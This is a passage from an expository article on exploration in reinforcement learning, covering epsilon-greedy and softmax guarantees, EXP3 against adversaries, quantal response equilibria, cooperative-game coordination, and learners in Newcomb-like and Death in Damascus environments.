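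Singh and colleagues also covered choosers that never stop exploring, provided that the probability of each action depends only on its rank among the estimates, as it does with constant ε. SARSA(0) then converges to the best policy available to a chooser that must keep making these random choices, which may differ from the best policy overall. In their three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, one action is worth 75.8 and its rival 74.9 if the chooser never explores. If it explores half the time, the rival is better, by 58.8 to 58.6, because the other action leads to a state where a random choice loses a lot of reward. The result does not cover softmax at a constant temperature, because its probabilities also depend on the size of the estimates.

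### When short deviations are enough

In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) worked out which tasks epsilon-greedy can learn in a reasonable time. Their learner attempts the task in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it refits its value estimates to all past data, and then it explores around its greedy policy by a fixed rule.

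To abandon a bad policy, the learner only has to discover some better one. If an alternative earns Δ more per episode, detecting the difference through the noise takes about 1/Δ² relevant episodes. If exploration reaches the relevant situations only 1/c as often as the alternative itself would, the learner needs about c/Δ² episodes. The "myopic exploration gap" of a policy is therefore

α = the largest value of Δ/√c over all alternatives.

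(This α has nothing to do with the step size in SARSA.) The formal definition also requires exploration to cover the current policy's own situations at least 1/c as often as that policy does. Dann and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the number of episodes the learner spends on any given set of bad policies is at most of order

H² × d × ln c / α²,

times a further logarithmic factor. In this bound, α is the smallest gap in the set, c is the largest value needed, and d measures the complexity of the learner's value functions. For a table, d is at most the number of states times the number of actions. The learner's functions must be able to represent the true values and every intermediate target of the fitting procedure. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the dependence on 1/α² is unavoidable.

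In their grid-world examples, an agent has 13 steps to reach a goal, just enough if it makes no detour. When the only reward is at the goal, some bad policies have α = ½(ε/K)^(13/2). With four actions and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is then about 3 × 10²¹. If the path also has a small reward every B steps, any bad policy can collect another reward by changing at most B actions. Then α is at least (1/26)(ε/K)^(B/2), and with a reward every two steps, 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million, which is still a lot of episodes but few enough for a computer to simulate.

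The same small rewards make the task hard again if they lead away from the goal. Epsilon-greedy learns to follow them into the wrong corner, and then needs a long series of deviations to find the larger reward. Frequent rewards therefore help only if each one brings the chooser closer to a better policy.

Actions that hardly affect the next state also make exploration easy, since every policy then leads to much the same states. In the extreme case, a contextual bandit, regret over T episodes grows as T^(2/3) with a well-chosen ε, so the average loss halves when the number of episodes rises eightfold. The worst-case bound for episodes of H steps is T^((H+1)/(H+2)), so with 13 steps, halving the average loss would take about 33,000 times as many episodes. The corresponding guarantee for softmax replaces ε with exp(−1/τ), which is about 0.00005 at a temperature τ of 0.1, so in the worst case,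 giving high reward a strong weight greatly increases regret.

These results apply to large neural networks only if the networks satisfy the assumptions and have a moderate d, and both conditions are hard to verify. In *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022) proved sublinear regret for deep networks by assuming that the true value function is smooth and that the learner can draw independent samples from its stored experience. They acknowledge that epsilon-greedy still needs exponentially many samples in the worst case.

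### Holding a random action for several steps

Ordinary epsilon-greedy tends to dither. If a robot takes a random step left, its next step is probably a greedy one that undoes the move. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, kept the coin toss but made the chooser persist:

1. With probability 1 − ε, take the greedy action for one step.
2. Otherwise, draw an action uniformly and draw a duration n from a fixed distribution.
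3. Repeat that action for n steps, then return to the coin toss.

They recommend a zeta distribution, in which the probability of a duration n is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of durations are a single step, but about 3% are 20 steps or longer. If the same action is correct at every step of the 20-step task, a chooser with ε at 0.1 has a chance of at least about 1 in 640 of completing the sequence on each attempt, compared with 1 in 10²⁶ for ordinary epsilon-greedy.

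The long tail matters when the designer doesn't know how far away the reward is. With a cap of 10,000 steps, the zeta durations average about six steps. A distribution with the same average and an exponential tail would do equally well when the reward is 20 steps away, but would produce a run of 200 steps only once in about 10¹⁶ draws, compared with once in 330 for the zeta distribution. Durations drawn uniformly up to 10,000 would reach any distance, but the chooser would hardly ever exploit what it knew. Some ecologists use similar long-tailed distributions to describe the paths of foraging animals.

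Persistence also increases the total amount of exploration. At ε = 0.1, a chooser with these durations would spend about 40% of a long episode on exploratory actions, instead of 10%. When an experiment compares choosers with and without persistence at the same ε, some of the benefit may therefore come from exploring more.

Dabney and colleagues reported much faster learning on four small tasks, including MountainCar. They also tried the method on 57 Atari games with two learning programs, R2D2 and Rainbow. In the table, a median score of 1 is human level, and the last column is the average shortfall from human level across all games, with a shortfall of zero for games where the program did at least as well as people.

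| Program | Median score | Shortfall below human level |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with a novelty bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with repeated random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow with epsilon-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with repeated random actions | 2.30 | 0.130 |

The improvements in the median are small, and each R2D2 result averages only three runs. The reduction of about a quarter in R2D2's shortfall is more relevant, because it reflects the games that were still difficult. The novelty bonus often did better on the hardest games but lowered scores on others.

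Repeating an action helps only if it has much the same effect from one state to the next. When Dabney and colleagues scrambled what the actions did in each state of a small task, repetition lost its advantage over ordinary epsilon-greedy. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found that drawing durations from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact. Choosing the duration according to how unfamiliar the state was gave better results.

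### Softmax averages with more than one answer

On-policy learning with softmax can be circular, because the estimates determine the action probabilities, the probabilities determine how much reward the policy receives, and that reward determines the new estimates.

Suppose a task has one state and two actions. "Leave" ends the task with no reward, while "stay" pays 0.02 and returns to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.98) = 1. At a softmax temperature of 0.1, the on-policy value of staying must satisfy

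Q = 0.02 + 0.98 × P × Q, where P = 1/(1 + exp(−10Q)) is the probability of staying.

This equation has three solutions, at about 0.05, 0.30 and 1.00. A chooser that values staying at 0.05 leaves more than a third of the time, so staying is worth only 0.05 to it. A chooser that values staying at 1 almost never leaves, so its estimate is also correct. The middle solution is unstable, and repeated updates move the estimate away from it. If the estimate starts at zero, it settles at 0.05, and the chooser gets a twentieth of the available value. At temperatures above about 0.15 only the low solution exists, and below about 0.067 only the high one does.

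Updates that use a greedy or epsilon-greedy average have a single solution. If every estimate changes by at most some amount, the average changes by no more than that amount, a property called non-expansion, and discounting then shrinks the error at each update. A softmax average can change by more than the estimates do, because raising the highest estimate also increases its weight. At a temperature of 0.1, raising one estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 while the other stays at 0 raises the softmax average by about 0.11. Multiplied by a discount factor of 0.98, that is still more than 0.1, so the error grows.

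In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2017) published what they believed was the first example of a task with two such solutions. When they ran SARSA on it at an inverse temperature of 16.55, noise in the updates kept moving the estimates between the two solutions, and the estimates never settled.

Their remedy is an average called mellowmax. For n values x₁ to xₙ and a positive setting ω, it is

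ln[(exp(ωx₁) + … + exp(ωxₙ)) / n] / ω.

Mellowmax approaches the plain average as ω falls to zero and the maximum as ω grows. If each value rises by at most δ, each exponential grows by a factor of at most exp(ωδ), and so does their average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by ω turns this factor back into a rise of at most δ. Mellowmax is therefore a non-expansion, and learning with it has a single solution. To act, the chooser uses softmax with a separate temperature in each state, set so that the average value of its choices equals the mellowmax value.

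Mellowmax's single solution is not necessarily a good one. In the stay-or-leave task, the value of staying under mellowmax is about 0.04 when ω is 10, 0.32 when ω is 50 and 0.66 when ω is 100. The value now rises smoothly with ω and no longer depends on the starting estimate, but a chooser that keeps randomizing still can't collect the full reward of 1.

### Video games

DeepMind's deep Q-network, published in 2015, combined Q-learning with a neural network that estimated values from the pixels of Atari games. It explored by epsilon-greedy, with ε falling from 1 on a fixed schedule. In a later version that Dabney and colleagues used with Rainbow, ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 4 million frames and then stayed there. At that final value, with 18 Atari actions to choose from, a particular non-greedy action has a 1 in 1,800 chance of being chosen at each step, and a particular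 sequence of two has a chance of about 1 in 3 million.

This was enough for many games with frequent rewards, but the deep Q-network scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before earning any points. Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture became standard tests for the same reason. By the late 2010s, researchers were adding novelty bonuses to the game's own rewards. In random network distillation, for instance, a network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Its errors are large on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives them as extra reward. One weakness is that unpredictable noise can also look novel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards progress in learning instead of prediction error, and reports a nontrivial score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for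 random network distillation.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) returns to random actions but saves the progress they make. Many copies of the game run at once, each acting at random for a few steps. Copies that die restart from the position of the copy with the highest score, or from the least familiar position if scores are tied. Once the search finds a good route, a separate stage trains a policy on it, starting near the end and working backwards.

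In the 20-step task, a chooser that can save its position after every five correct steps needs about 32 attempts for each part and 128 in total, instead of a million. Recognizing progress before any reward arrives is difficult, and the familiarity measure is meant to help with this. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge, and a search about ten times as efficient as novelty bonuses. But the search has to be able to reset the game to earlier positions, and this kind of reset is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot.

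Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, avoid resets. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns which parts of a game are hard to reach from one another and trains itself to travel between them. The agent can choose each of these skills, called options, as an additional action, so a single decision can take it across a room. On ten difficult games, they report the best results among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Wayfarer still randomizes, through noise in the network that estimates values, but a random choice can now start a sequence of actions.

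Simple randomization is still used where rewards are frequent. *StaQ* used a constant ε of 0.05 on top of a softmax policy because this clearly helped in simplified versions of two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, though it made less difference in other tasks.

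## Opponents and partners who also adapt

An opponent who knows a chooser's deterministic rule can set the rewards to defeat it. Suppose there are two arms, and each turn the opponent works out which arm the chooser will take, puts a reward of 0 on that arm and puts 1 on the other. UCB1 is deterministic if it breaks ties in a fixed order, so the opponent can predict every choice, and the chooser earns nothing in 10,000 turns. One of the two arms must have carried the reward of 1 on at least 5,000 of those turns, so always choosing that arm would have earned at least 5,000 from the same rewards.

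A little randomness helps only slightly. Epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 would earn about 500, because it still takes the predictable arm 95% of the time. Choosing by a fair coin would earn 5,000 on average, because the opponent knows the rule but can't predict the toss. An opponent who could also predict the toss, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, could again leave the chooser with nothing. A chooser who always tosses a coin also never learns, and so would earn only half the available reward even if one arm always gave 1. The chooser needs a rule that learns from rewards and stays hard to predict.

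### EXP3

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave such a rule. They assumed only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, EXP3, keeps a weight w(i) for each of K arms, starting at 1, and has one setting, γ, between 0 and 1. Each turn, the chooser

1. gives each arm i the probability p(i) = (1 − γ) × w(i) / [sum of all weights] + γ/K;
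2. draws an arm from these probabilities and receives its reward x;
3. records an estimated reward of x/p(i) for that arm and 0 for all the others;
4. multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γ × estimated reward / K).

EXP3 gives each arm a weight equal to the exponential of γ/K times its estimated total reward, where K is the number of arms. It combines softmax over these estimated totals, at a temperature of K/γ, with epsilon-greedy's uniform draw, made with probability ε = γ. In terms of average reward per turn, the softmax temperature is K/(γt), which falls as the number of turns t grows. With two arms and γ = 0.01, this temperature is 0.2 at turn 1,000 and 0.02 at turn 10,000.

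The division in step 3 corrects for unequal sampling. If the chooser takes an arm with probability 0.2 and receives a reward of 0.6, EXP3 records 0.6/0.2 = 3. It records 0 for that arm whenever the chooser takes another, so the estimate averages 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the true reward. Without the division, an arm could build up a large total just because the chooser took it often. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that theorists understand softmax with this correction much better than softmax over plain averages.

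The uniform share γ/K keeps the chooser testing arms that did badly early on, in case their rewards improve later. It also limits how much a rare draw can change the weights. No probability falls below γ/K, so no reward estimate exceeds K/γ, and no weight can grow by more than a factor of e in one turn.

Regret now means the shortfall from the best single arm, judged on the rewards that the opponent actually set. Auer and colleagues proved that

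expected regret ≤ (e − 1) × γ × [best arm's total] + K ln K / γ.

The first term grows with γ because a larger γ means more random draws and bigger jumps in the weights. The second falls with γ because a small γ makes learning slow. If the chooser knows the number of turns T and balances the two terms, regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). For two arms and 10,000 turns, the balancing γ is about 0.009 and the bound is 310. Against the opponent who left UCB1 with nothing, EXP3 would earn at least 4,690 on average. A single run can do worse than the average, and Auer and colleagues give a more complicated version whose bound holds with high probability.

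This regret grows with √T, while good methods for fixed odds have logarithmic regret. The opponent's malice explains less of this difference than it seems to. Auer and colleagues showed that for any rule and any T, some fixed odds lead to regret of order √(KT). In their construction, every arm pays half the time except one, which pays slightly more often. With two arms and 10,000 turns, that arm's advantage is about 0.0035, too small to detect reliably in that time. Logarithmic bounds apply when the advantage stays constant as T grows, but here the opponent chooses it after seeing T.

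The bounds also cover an opponent who reacts to the chooser's past draws. Regret is then a less useful measure, because it doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded to different choices. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.8 and arm B gives 0.9 if the chooser took A on the previous turn, but they give 0 and 0.1 if it took B. B is better by 0.1 on every turn, so a chooser with low regret ends up taking B almost always and gets about 0.1 per turn, when it could have got 0.8 by always taking A.

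Low regret gives a stronger guarantee in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value v, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee by randomizing. Auer and colleagues proved that a version of EXP3 earns an average payoff per round that approaches v or better, without knowing the payoffs in advance or seeing the opponent's moves. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound implies that the average is at most about 0.012 below v after a million rounds.

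### When both players use softmax

EXP3 guards against the worst opponent, but many ordinary opponents usually choose the better option and sometimes don't. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, described games in which all players behave this way and expect the others to do the same. In the most common version of their quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a softmax of expected payoffs, which depend on the other players' probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies all these conditions at once. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so nobody chooses an action with a lower expected payoff than another available action. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that their equilibrium always exists and approaches a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero.

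Matching pennies shows the difference. Two players each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. In a laboratory version by the economist Jack Ochs, Row won four times as much for matching on heads (1.114 cents) as on tails (0.279 cents), and Column won 1.114 cents for any mismatch. These amounts are converted to 1982 US cents.

If Row chooses heads with probability p and Column with probability q, a softmax equilibrium at temperature τ satisfies

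p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[1.114q − 0.279(1 − q)]/τ)),

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.114[(1 − p) − p]/τ)).

Substituting the second equation into the first leaves one unknown, which a computer can find by trial and error.

| | Row chooses heads | Column chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Very high temperature | 50% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 55.8% | 21.7% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

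The solution at a temperature of 0.5 can be checked directly. If Column chooses heads 37.2% of the time, heads is worth 0.414 to Row and tails 0.175. Softmax divides the difference by 0.5 and converts the result into a 61.8% chance that Row chooses heads. Column then wins more often with tails and chooses heads 37.2% of the time, as assumed.

In the Nash equilibrium, Row's larger prize for heads does not change how often Row plays heads. Instead, Column avoids heads just enough to make Row indifferent between heads and tails. When the players use softmax, Row tends to favor heads, as one would naively expect.

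Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, refitted the model to Ochs's data, choosing the temperature that made the observed choices most likely in each block of rounds.

| Rounds | Row heads, observed | Row heads, fitted | Column heads, observed | Column heads, fitted | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 0.64 |
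| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | almost 0 |

The fit is excellent in rounds 33–48 but is off by nearly nine points for Row in the first block. It still captures the direction of most departures from Nash play. Column always chose heads more than 20% of the time, and Row chose it more than half the time in all but the last four rounds.

Those last rounds also show how unreliable a fitted temperature can be. A second estimation method, which uses the payoffs implied by the observed choices, put the temperature at infinity instead of zero. Both players had chosen the lower-paying option more often than the higher-paying one, and no positive temperature produces that. Short records give imprecise estimates even when the model is true. Turocy simulated 50 rounds of softmax play a hundred times at an inverse temperature of 1.5, and the estimates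 ranged from 0 to 5.2.

### Can the theory be wrong?

An adjustable temperature lets a theory fit more data, and the general form of quantal response equilibrium is far more flexible still, because its random errors can follow distributions other than the Gumbel distribution that softmax assumes. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the error distributions are not specified in advance, the theory can explain any behaviour in any game of this kind, even under strong restrictions on the errors.

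For example, Row chose heads only 45.5% of the time in the last four rounds, although heads was worth about 0.12 more than tails. This would happen if Row misjudged the value of heads by −0.2 with probability 0.545 and by +0.24 otherwise, errors that average out to zero. The unrestricted theory allows such errors even though nothing in the payoffs suggests them.

One reply is to restrict the choice rule instead of the errors. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, a book chapter, requires choice probabilities to satisfy four axioms, including that a better action is chosen more often than a worse one. These axioms alone rule out many outcomes. The chapter shows that in Ochs's asymmetric matching pennies game, they require Row to choose heads at least half the time. If Row chose heads less often, Column would favour heads. Heads would then have the higher expected payoff for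 Row, so Row would have to favour it after all. The same reasoning keeps Column's probability of choosing heads between 20% and 50%. The first three blocks of data fall within these limits, but the last does not.

A stricter test would fix the temperature in one game and use it to predict play in another. The estimates that Turocy quotes from McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that a temperature estimated in one game may not carry over to another. They correspond to temperatures of about 0.8 and 4 cents in two other laboratory games, compared with 0.3 to 0.64 in the first three blocks of Ochs's game. Turocy thinks the model is mainly useful for estimating other things, such as players' aversion to risk, while allowing for noisy choices.

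### Partners with a common reward

Partners who share every reward can still learn the wrong thing. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrated this with the climbing game. Each of two players chooses A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
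| Row B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both players to choose A, but learners start out choosing almost at random. Against a random partner, Row's rewards for A, B and C average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and Column's average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Softmax over these averages moves both players to C, where each gets 5. Row then finds that B gives 6 against C and switches to B. Column then finds that B gives 7 against Row's B and switches too. Both stay at B because a player who tries A alone gets −30. If the partner chooses only A or B, A is the better choice only when the partner chooses it at least 47% of the time.

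Claus and Boutilier also used simpler games to test learners that could see their partner's actions. Seeing them helped surprisingly little, because although such a learner has a reward estimate for each pair of actions, softmax still weights each of its own actions by the average reward against the partner's past behaviour.

Weighting each action by its best past payoff solves the problem in the climbing game. Row's actions score 11, 7 and 5, and Column's score 11, 7 and 6, so both players choose A. The rule fails on slot machines, where a rare win is luck. In the climbing game, A's bad payoffs come from the choices of a partner who is also learning, and its highest payoff is what it earns once the two players coordinate.

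If payoffs are also noisy, a learner has to separate the effect of noise from the effect of its partner's choices. Suppose that when both players choose B, they get 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a sure 7. B now has the highest possible payoff, so learners who judge each action only by its highest payoff settle on B and average 7.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a compromise for players who can't see each other's actions. They apply softmax to

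E(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × Rmax(a),

where Q(a) is the learned average, Rmax(a) the highest reward action a has ever given, F(a) the fraction of its trials that gave that reward, and c a weight. At c = 10, against a random partner, Row's scores in the original game are 30.3 for A, 17.7 for B and 18.3 for C, so A comes out well ahead. The noisy 14 doesn't change this, because it is twice as large as 7 but appears half as often.

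Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, compared several methods in 500 trials of 5,000 rounds each, with exploration tuned for each method. The table gives the share of trials in which the players learned to choose A together. The last column shows results for a game in which every pair of actions pays one of two amounts at random.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Noise on two Bs | Noise everywhere |
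|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 12% | not reported | not reported |
| Best reward only | 100% | 7% | not reported |
| Larger steps up than down | 100% | 60% | not reported |
| Kapetanakis and Kudenko's heuristic | 100% | 100% | 21% |

The heuristic fails when every reward is noisy. Two players who both choose A now receive either 10 or 12, so A's highest reward appears only half as often as before, even with perfect coordination. Against a random partner, the scores for A, B and C become 13.7, 17.7 and 23.7, so C ranks first. Coordination doesn't restore the right order either, because A would score 71 if the pair always chose it and B would score 77, even though A has the higher average reward.

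The heuristic also needs a suitable temperature schedule. Matignon and colleagues lowered the temperature from 500 to 1. When they used a constant ε of 0.1 instead, success with fixed payoffs fell to 23%. If a player has tried A many times before both players happen to choose it, the new record of 11 counts as one success among all those trials, so F(A) drops almost to zero. Resetting the count at each new record, and using F to average Q and Rmax instead of adding a bonus, restored 100% success in the first two games, but success was only 35% when every payoff was noisy.

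### Changing the temperature can change the equilibrium

A game can have several softmax equilibria, and a change of temperature can remove the one the players are in. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied this in a continuous version of Q-learning. The probability x(i) of action i grows at the proportional rate

β × [payoff of i − average payoff] − α × [ln x(i) − average of ln x].

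The first term shifts choices towards actions with high expected payoffs, and the second moves the probabilities back towards equality. The ratio α/β acts as the temperature, and the players settle at softmax equilibria. The equation uses exact expected payoffs, so it omits the sampling noise that real learners face.

One example is a stag hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 3 each, and two who both go for hares get 1.5 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 2. Going for the stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner does so more than 60% of the time. When both players use softmax with the same temperature τ, the probability x of hunting the stag in a symmetric equilibrium satisfies x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2.5x − 1.5)/τ)).

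Suppose the players begin by hunting the stag together and then slowly raise and lower the temperature.

| Temperature | Chance that each player hunts the stag |
|---|---|
| 0.1, at the start | over 99.9% |
| 0.36 | 85% |
| 0.37 | 2% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.1, at the end | under 0.1% |

As the temperature rises from 0.36 to 0.37, the equilibrium with mostly stag hunting disappears, and the players move to the remaining one, where they mostly hunt hares. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring back stag hunting, because hunting hares is also self-sustaining. When the temperature returns to its starting value, the players earn half their original payoff.

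In a stag hunt, random exploration by one hunter is enough to move both from stag to hares. While one hunter chooses at random, stag is worth 1.5 on average to the other and hare 1.75, so the other switches to hares. When the first hunter becomes greedy again, hares are the better choice for both.

The same process can help players who begin in a poor equilibrium. In another of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, both players gain from moving to the second action together, and a period of high temperature takes them there. Leonardos and Piliouras also tried a game with ten actions per player, starting from 100 different points. The players first settled in various equilibria, moved to near-uniform choice as the temperature rose, and all reached the best outcome after it fell. In two-action games where both players prefer the same outcome, the result depends on which action does better against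 a partner who chooses at random, and that may not be the action with the best joint payoff. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that a period of exploration can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game.

When players prefer different outcomes, the timing of their exploration also affects which outcome they reach. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Leonardos and Piliouras kept one player's temperature schedule the same and changed the other's, and the pair ended up in a different equilibrium.

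## Environments that predict the chooser

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone has predicted. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

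Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward given that the chooser takes it. It therefore recommends one-boxing, since one-boxers nearly always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the most reward. It therefore recommends two-boxing, since the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty.

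Philosophers usually discuss a single choice by someone who knows the rules. A learner that faces the problem repeatedly has only its past rewards to guide it, and what it learns depends on what the predictor can foresee.

### A learner with epsilon-greedy choice

Suppose first that the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its random draws. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the predictor puts the million in the box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 1,000,000p on average, and two-boxing pays 1,000 more than that for every p.

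Suppose the learner uses epsilon-greedy choice with ε at 0.1 and keeps its policy fixed during each long round. After each round, it compares the two actions' average rewards from that round and makes the better action its greedy choice for the next. Each round has to last several million choices because the rewards vary so much that a difference of 1,000 could easily go unnoticed in a shorter round. Two-boxing has the higher average in every round, so the learner settles on it.

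The learner now one-boxes only when it explores, on 5% of turns, so the opaque box is full 5% of the time. Two-boxing pays 51,000 on average and one-boxing 50,000, for an overall average of 0.95 × 51,000 + 0.05 × 50,000 = 50,950. Without exploration the learner would get 1,000. Exploration therefore accounts for nearly all its income, even though the learner estimates that one-boxing pays 1,000 less than two-boxing.

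If the predictor foresees the actual draw, one-boxing always pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays 1,000. The learner prefers one-boxing as soon as it has tried both, and at ε = 0.1 it averages 950,050. With an imperfect predictor that is right equally often about both actions, one-boxing still has the higher average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under either predictor, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) on average, so the best policy is to always one-box. But the learner compares actions, which leads it to the best policy only when the predictor foresees the draw.

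### Ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied this kind of problem in general. In their model, the reward and the next state depend on the current state, the action and the policy. The learner's estimates Q(s, a) take no account of the policy. (They point out that a predictor of the action itself needs no special model, since the reward then depends only on the action.)

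A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the chooser follows that policy. Always one-boxing fails this test against a predictor that knows the policy, because the opaque box is always full and one-boxing pays 1,000,000 when two-boxing would pay 1,001,000. Always two-boxing passes, because it pays 1,000 when one-boxing would pay nothing. Every mixture of the two fails, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. The idea comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best once the chooser has decided.

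Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, under two conditions:

- the learner becomes greedy in the limit;
- if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy.

If the limit were not ratifiable, the learner would regularly take some action that was worse than an alternative. Its estimates would eventually reveal the difference and it would change its choices, so the policy would not have converged. An environment is continuous if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the odds. In any such environment, Q-learning and SARSA with a table of estimates meet the second condition if they explore endlessly and use suitable step sizes, as in the earlier convergence proof for SARSA.

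The result depends on the learner continuing to explore forever. If a purely greedy learner tries each option once, and the predictor knows that both trials are coming, the learner gets 1,000,000 from one-boxing and 1,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes from then on. For learners that may stop exploring, Bell and colleagues proved only that all the actions in the limit policy must be equally good under that policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

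The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy converges. A learner that averages rewards over its whole history, instead of starting over each round, usually won't settle on two-boxing. Suppose it has made 10,000 choices with one-boxing as its greedy action and ε at 0.1. Typically it has one-boxed 9,500 times for an average of 950,000 and two-boxed 500 times for an average of 951,000, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor knows the new policy, so the next opaque box is probably empty, and that single reward of 1,000 lowers the two-boxing average to about 949,100. The learner then switches back. Its policy never converges, but it one-boxes about 95% of the time.

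A learner of this kind that begins with two-boxing is also likely to end up one-boxing, because an early accidental million can make one-boxing look better, and the predictor then fills the box far more often. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies, for learners whose exploration fades away, allow this behaviour. An action that looks better on occasional trials can still have a long-run frequency of zero if it pays worse when the learner takes it regularly.

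In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) tested standard learning programs in environments that can simulate the learner. In one, a button appears on a quarter of turns, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the learner's actions have no effect. The environment runs a copy of the learner to find out whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. A learner that pushes with probability x averages 0.5 − x per turn, so it should never push.

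Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45 and a deep Q-network −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy by gradient, averaged −0.50 and −0.24, so the problem isn't limited to the value-based learners in the theorem. PPO's score, the best of the four, corresponds to pushing about 74% of the time.

### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues proved that every continuous environment has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. Their main example is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the man's policy.

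The man gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the man's policy assigns to it. If he stays in Damascus with probability p, Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo 10p. The values are equal only at p = 0.5, so a fair coin toss is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

An epsilon-greedy learner can't settle on a fair coin toss, because it always favours one city. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the greedy action is to stay. Death comes to Damascus 95% of the time, so staying is worth 0.5 and fleeing 9.5. The learner eventually makes fleeing its greedy action, Death then goes mostly to the other city, and the learner eventually switches back. The man may divide his time equally between the cities over the years, but at any moment he strongly favours one, so he averages only 0.95 per turn. Reducing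 ε to 0.01 cuts the average to 0.10.

Softmax can choose both cities with equal probability, so it may converge. Bell and colleagues tested it on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. In this version, staying in Damascus with probability 1/3 is ratifiable and best, with an average reward of 6.67. Their softmax learner reliably found this mixture as long as the temperature fell slowly enough. If the temperature falls too fast, the learner can get stuck choosing Aleppo, for a reward of 5 per turn.

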